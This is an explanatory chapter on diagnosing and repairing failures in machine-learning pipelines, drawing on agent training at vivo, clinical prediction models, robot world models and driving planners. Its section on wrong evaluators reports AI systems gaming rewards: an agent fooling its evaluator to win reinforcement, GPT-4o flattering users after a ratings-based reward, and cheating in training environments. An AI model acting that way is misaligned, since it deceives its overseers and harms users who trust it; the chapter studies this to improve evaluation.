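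## Choosing the repair and confirming that it worked

Knowing which part of the pipeline failed narrows the choice of repair but doesn't settle it. An engineer who traces a failure to the predictive model could add a constant to its forecasts, retrain it or build a new one. The smallest repair that would correct the fault is usually best, because it needs less data and is easier to test and undo. The engineer then has to check that the repair had the effect expected from the diagnosis.

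### How vivo sorts failures before repairing them

The Chinese phone maker vivo has built a procedure that links each diagnosis to a repair. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains BlueLM-GUI, an agent that operates phone apps by reading the screen and tapping, typing and swiping. The agent practises on hundreds of real phones, where attempts are expensive to collect and often fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

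The procedure starts with the verdict. Three kinds of evaluator examine each attempt. A *state checker* reads the phone's files, logs and network traffic to see, for example, whether a file was downloaded. A *milestone checker* breaks the task into steps and looks for evidence of each one. A *path checker* reads the whole sequence of screens and actions to judge whether it makes sense or only appears to reach the goal.

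If any of them finds a safety violation, such as a direct payment, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise the verdict depends on how they vote.

| State checker | Milestone and path checkers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Any combination | Failure |
| Success | At least one does not object | Success |
| Success | Both object | A person decides |
| Can't read the result | Both accept | Success |
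| Can't read the result | Both reject | Failure |
| Can't read the result | They disagree | A person decides |

Successful attempts become training examples. For each failure, the procedure looks for a cause in a fixed order:

1. Did something in the environment interfere, such as a pop-up, a lost connection, a missing permission or an app crash?
2. Was the task badly specified, or did a verification rule reject a correct result?
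3. If neither, what did the agent do wrong?

The order matters because a lost connection and an agent that loses track of its task can leave nearly identical records but need different repairs. Blaming the agent for a bad connection would produce training data meant to correct a weakness the agent may not have.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| Environment failure | Repair the phone's setup automatically and collect the attempt again |
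| Defective task | Send the task back for rewriting |
| Defective verification rule | Correct the rule and evaluate the attempt again |
| One wrong step by the agent | Keep the correct steps before it, have a stronger AI model or a person supply the right action, and train on the result |
| Task beyond the agent's ability | Shorten the task to the part the agent completed, and train on that |
| Mistake that recurs across tasks | Generate new tasks that require the missing skill, and have the agent practise them |

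In one example, the agent compared the price of headphones in two shopping apps but couldn't buy them because the phone had no payment method. The procedure removes the purchase from the task and keeps the comparison as a training example. The missing payment method was arguably a fault in the phone's setup, so even a fixed sequence of checks leaves room for judgement.

The procedure also has two gaps. It looks for causes only in attempts that the evaluators judged to be failures, so a failed attempt wrongly marked as a success goes into the training data unexamined. And engineers can't return a real phone to an earlier state, so they have to wait for the next round of attempts to see whether a corrected action works.

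BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4 percent on vivo's own benchmark, compared with 82.3 percent for the best competing model. This doesn't show that attribution helped, because Ye and colleagues did not compare training with and without it, though they tested the effects of several other parts of the training. They also designed the benchmark partly around mistakes that vivo's models had made. On AndroidWorld, a public benchmark, BlueLM-GUI scored 84.9 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for the best competitor.

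### Repairs from smallest to largest

| Source | Smallest repair | Larger repair | Largest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator used as a test | Correct the grader and rescore saved results | Correct the tasks and run the system again | Build a new test |
| Observation | Recalibrate the sensor or restore the missing input | Replace the sensor or data source | Add an independent source |
| Predictive model | Recalibrate its forecasts | Refit it on recent data | Rebuild it with new inputs |
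| Policy | Search more options | Train it on the situations it handles badly | Redesign it |
| Objective | Correct a limit or weight and choose again | Correct the objective and retrain the policy | Design a new objective |

Correcting a grader usually takes the least work. But if the same grader supplied the reward in training, rescoring the saved results isn't enough. The system may have learned the wrong behavior from the grader's mistakes, so engineers may also need to retrain it from a copy saved before they began using that grader.

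Recalibrating a sensor requires checking it at more than one level. Suppose a sensor reads 70 cm when the tank's true level is 80 cm. It may read 10 cm too low at every level, or it may read 12.5 percent too low. A check at 40 cm would show 30 cm in the first case and 35 cm in the second. If an engineer skips that check and adds 10 cm to every reading, the sensor may then read 5 cm too high at 40 cm. If the error changes from day to day, recalibration won't help and the engineer should replace the sensor.

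### Recalibrating, refitting or rebuilding a predictive model

Medical statisticians have studied the size of repairs closely, because formulas that predict patients' risks become less accurate as patients and treatments change. Many of these formulas multiply each risk factor by a weight, add up the results and a constant called the *intercept*, and convert the total to a probability. *Learning from drops*, a paper on cancer tests, describes several levels of update:

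1. Change only the intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's risk.
2. Also multiply the total by a common factor, which spreads the predicted risks out or brings them closer together.
3. Re-estimate some or all of the individual weights.
4. Add new risk factors.

Levels 1 and 2 are forms of *recalibration*. They normally leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so they suit a formula that still ranks patients well but gives probabilities that are too high or too low.

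*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied the first three levels to a formula that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. We can use the published weights to calculate the risk for a 60-year-old of the lower-risk sex whose expected lung function after surgery is 70 percent of normal and who has no other listed risk factors. The last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that the formula assigns a higher risk to a patient who had complications than to one who didn't.

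| Update | Risk without open-chest surgery | Risk with open-chest surgery | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 19% | 0.694 |
| Intercept | 7% | 11% | 0.695 |
| Intercept and common factor | 6% | 11% | 0.695 |
| All weights | 5% | 2% | 0.703 |

Both recalibrations lower the predicted risks but keep open-chest surgery as the more dangerous option. Re-estimating every weight makes it appear safer. This may reflect a real difference between the hospitals, or it may be an accident of estimating nine numbers from limited data. The small gain in AUC is well within the margin of error.

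Davis and colleagues developed a test that recommends how much to update a prediction formula. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how they used the test to monitor a formula that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, they retrained the formula once and recalibrated it twice. They compared the updated formula with the original and with a version retrained every year. The updated formula's probabilities were more accurate than those of the original, which overestimated the risk.

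Other evidence also mostly favours small updates. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting at every update never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. By contrast, a test in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* selected refitting over recalibration in both datasets. In one of them, however, recalibration reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting reduced it only slightly more, to 0.157. Adding new information lowered it to 0.150.

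Sometimes it is best not to update a prediction formula. In simulations where the rate of events stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated formulas were less well calibrated than one left unchanged. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* therefore repeats earlier guidance to measure a formula's performance on new data before updating it.

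The same choice arises with the tank. If every forecast of the rise is 10 cm too low, adding 10 cm is enough. If forecasts are wrong only in wet hours, the engineer should refit the model, because adding a constant would make the dry-hour forecasts wrong. If melting snow has begun to run into the tank and the model has no input for snowmelt, the engineer needs to add that input.

### Teaching a predictive model to foresee failure

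Recalibration can't help a predictive model that gives nearly the same forecast for good and bad actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in models that predict the results of a robot's actions. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model predicted success for 79 percent of action sequences that had failed, and ranked successes above failures no better than chance.

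A likely reason is that successful demonstrations usually contain only one course of action from each starting point. A model can fit them without learning what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The researchers' repair, CureWM, supplies the missing comparisons:

1. Take a successful demonstration and alter the actions from some point on, for example by making the robot release an object too early.
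2. Do this at several levels of severity.
3. Carry out each altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the model further on the failures and the surviving successes, together with the original data.

The comparison model in the table received the same amount of further training, but only on the original data.

| Measure | Comparison model | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
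| Failures predicted to succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of ranking a success above a failure | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Successes predicted to fail | 31% | 38% |
| Robot's success rate on the tasks | 96.4% | 94.8% |

The 30 percent figure came from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38 percent. On a physical robot arm, the number of failed actions with success-like predictions fell from 27 to 10 out of 30.

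The choice of failures mattered as well as their number. In a separate test with 140 failures from each source, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores for successful and failed actions, compared with 0.014 for training on failures from the robot's own attempts. The altered demonstrations match a success up to the point of change, which may make the effect of the change easier to learn. However, the two sets also contained different kinds of failure.

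The repair failed on one group of tasks for which the training data contained no altered demonstrations, where CureWM still ranked successes and failures no better than chance. Xu and colleagues also did not show that better predictions improve the robot's control. Min and colleagues found the same gap between better forecasts and better planning.

### Changing the search, the training or the objective

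A policy error can come from too little search or from poor training. If a wider search finds a better action by the system's own measure, engineers can give the system more search time or better heuristics. If the policy handles certain situations badly, they need to train it on those situations. If the objective is wrong, they need to correct it before changing the search or the training.

The way a policy is trained can matter more than the amount of training. Ye and colleagues started with a version of their phone agent that succeeded on 74.9 percent of tasks in a basic test. After reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, it scored 73.9 percent. With the same algorithm on live devices, it scored 82.0 percent. Recordings contain only the results of past actions, so they can't show the agent what its new choices would lead to.

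*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses diagnosis to choose training data for automated driving planners, which turn camera images into a planned path. When a planned path leads to a collision, a language model classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather. It then describes the kind of scene the planner needs more training on, such as a dim road with unclear markings. A video generator creates similar scenes, and the planner trains on these together with its original data.

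| Extra training data | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes without diagnosis | 0.31% |
| Diagnosis without the video generator | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes based on diagnosis | 0.19% |

Adding diagnosis to the same generator cut the collision rate by more than a third, which is direct evidence that diagnosis can make training more useful. But the diagnosis identifies the kind of scene that caused trouble, not the part of the pipeline that failed. A collision in the rain could come from misreading an image or from deciding to drive too fast, and the system would generate more rainy scenes in either case.

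### When broad retraining is the right choice

Broad retraining makes sense when failures come from many small weaknesses that would be expensive to repair one by one. Suppose a system fails on 20 percent of tasks, with one fault causing 12 percentage points of the failures and 40 minor faults causing 0.2 points each. Repairing any one fault costs 10 units of budget, while retraining costs 100 and removes half of the failures caused by the minor faults.

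| Repair | Cost | Points of failure removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the main fault | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Repair one minor fault | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Retrain | 100 | 4 | 25 |

The engineers should repair the main fault first and then retrain. Retraining is also reasonable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed across most situations, or when one network does several jobs that engineers can't adjust separately.

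Before retraining, engineers need to check the observations and the evaluator, because these supply the training data and the score. They also need plenty of recent cases. In Ma, Jia and Zhang's *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, changing only the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole formula when current outcomes were scarce and the error was about the same for everyone. Engineers should also keep the old version, since retraining can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change.

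### What training on a wrong evaluator does

A false pass in a test misreports one result, but in training it teaches the system to repeat whatever earned it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that vivo used, the agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes actions from attempts with positive values more likely and actions from attempts with negative values less likely.

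Suppose there are eight attempts, and the evaluator gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (vivo's actual rewards are more detailed.)

| Group of eight attempts | Value for each rewarded attempt | Value for each unrewarded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Four true successes | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Eight failures, all judged correctly | None | 0 |
| Eight failures, one of them a false pass | +2.6 | −0.4 |

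In the last group, correct verdicts would have produced no change. Instead, the false pass gets more than twice as much reinforcement as a true success in the first group. If the agent got that pass by fooling the evaluator, it will try the same trick more often.

Ye and colleagues changed their evaluator to reduce such errors. The old version could pass an attempt that met any one of several conditions. The new version requires every condition on a list, checks each one against a particular screen, and judges each attempt five times. The agent trained with the new version scored 77.4 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the agent trained with the old one. The difference is about seven of the benchmark's 150 tasks, and the report gives no margin of error. The researchers introduced the stricter conditions and the repeated judging together, so we can't tell which change helped.

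Repeated judging corrects only random mistakes. If an evaluator errs at random 20 percent of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will be wrong about 6 percent of the time. But if a trick works on the evaluator every time, all five verdicts will be wrong.

An evaluator can also be wrong because it measures something slightly different from what people want. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

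The checks before release had a similar weakness. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update and began to roll it back three days later. More training on the same ratings would probably have made the flattery worse, because the model was already doing what the ratings rewarded.

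Anthropic's experiment with training environments that allowed cheating, described earlier, suggests that the damage from a flawed environment can spread beyond the original task. Fixing the environments afterwards would not by itself have removed what the model had already learned.

### Predicting what the repair should change

Before making a repair, an engineer should write down what it will change if the diagnosis is right, both in the repaired part's own output and in the final result. Predicting only that the failures will stop is too weak, because retraining the tank's predictive model on a bad gauge's readings would also stop the recorded failures.

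Suppose the engineer's log fits both a sensor reading 10 cm too low and a gauge reading 10 cm too high. The engineer suspects the sensor, installs a new one beside it and connects the controller to the replacement. The next hour starts at the same true level as the failed hour.

| What to check | If the old sensor was at fault | If the gauge was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new sensor readings | 70 and 80 | 70 and 70 |
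| Controller's forecast with the pump off | 95 | 85 |
| Pump | Runs | Stays off |
| Gauge at the end of the hour | Below 90 | 95 |

The two logs were identical before the repair, but the results now differ on every line. If the new sensor also reads 70, the engineer knows within minutes that the diagnosis was probably wrong.

### Replaying the failure and looking for new ones

The next check is to replay the original failure with the repaired system. If the system behaves differently from run to run, engineers need many replays of both the old and new versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30 to 15 percent, they would need about 120 runs of each version.

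A replay from saved inputs can confirm that the repaired system makes a different choice, but it can't show what would happen next. That requires a simulator or a real trial under similar conditions.

Engineers also need to test cases the repair was not supposed to affect. Ma and colleagues counted one driving planner's failures over three rounds of targeted training.

| Round | Failures carried over | New failures | Total |
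|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

On the simplest reading, the training corrected 12 of the original 22 failures and introduced 4 new ones. That is a correction rate of 55 percent and a net reduction in failures of 36 percent, so the paper's headline figure of 62.5 percent corrected does not follow from these counts. The evidence of improvement is also modest, because a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8 percent of the time if each changed result were equally likely to be a correction or a new failure.

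Finding no new failures is reassuring only if the test is large enough. If a repaired system handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a new failure, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of new failures is below 1 percent. With 30 cases, the limit is about 10 percent.

Repairing one part of a system can cause failures in another. When Xu and colleagues trained a robot's predictive model on failed grasps, it became better at distinguishing good actions from bad. But the same network also controlled the robot, which then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Engineers who tested only the predictions would have missed this drop. After training on a wider range of failures, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts.

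### Using a separate evaluator

The final evaluator should have played no part in choosing or training the repair. Otherwise the repair may have exploited that evaluator's mistakes, and those same mistakes will lead it to approve the result. Using a different program as the final evaluator isn't enough if it measures the same thing as the earlier one, as the user trials of GPT-4o showed.

A single measure can also make the wrong change look like an improvement. Xu and colleagues trained a version of their model after labelling every altered demonstration as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This version predicted success for fewer of the training failures, but it gave low scores to nearly everything. Its average score for successful actions fell to 0.147, on a scale where 0.5 separated success from failure.

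As an independent check on the physical robot, three people from outside the research team judged predicted videos without knowing which model had produced them. For 15 actions that had failed on the robot, most judges saw success in 8 of the unrepaired model's predictions and none of the repaired model's. The automatic measure counted 13 successes for the unrepaired model and 6 for the repaired one. The judges therefore confirmed that the repair reduced false predictions of success, but their ratings also showed that the automatic measure reported success too often.

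For the same reason, engineers should set aside some recent cases before they begin the repair. If they keep adjusting the system after looking at those cases, the cases become part of the repair and the engineers need new ones.

### Reopening the diagnosis

If a prediction fails, the engineer should first check that the repair is running. In the decision system described earlier, the export step packaged an untrained network, so any improvement to its training would have seemed to have no effect.

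If the repair is running, the repaired part's own output shows what to do next. Suppose the new sensor agrees with a measuring rod but the tank still goes over its limit. Then the sensor repair was correct, and there is another fault to find. The engineer should keep the new sensor, because faults can interact and the next repair may not work without it.

If the old sensor also agrees with the rod, the original diagnosis was wrong. The engineer should undo any correction made to the readings and return to the explanations that still fit the evidence, including the new measurement.
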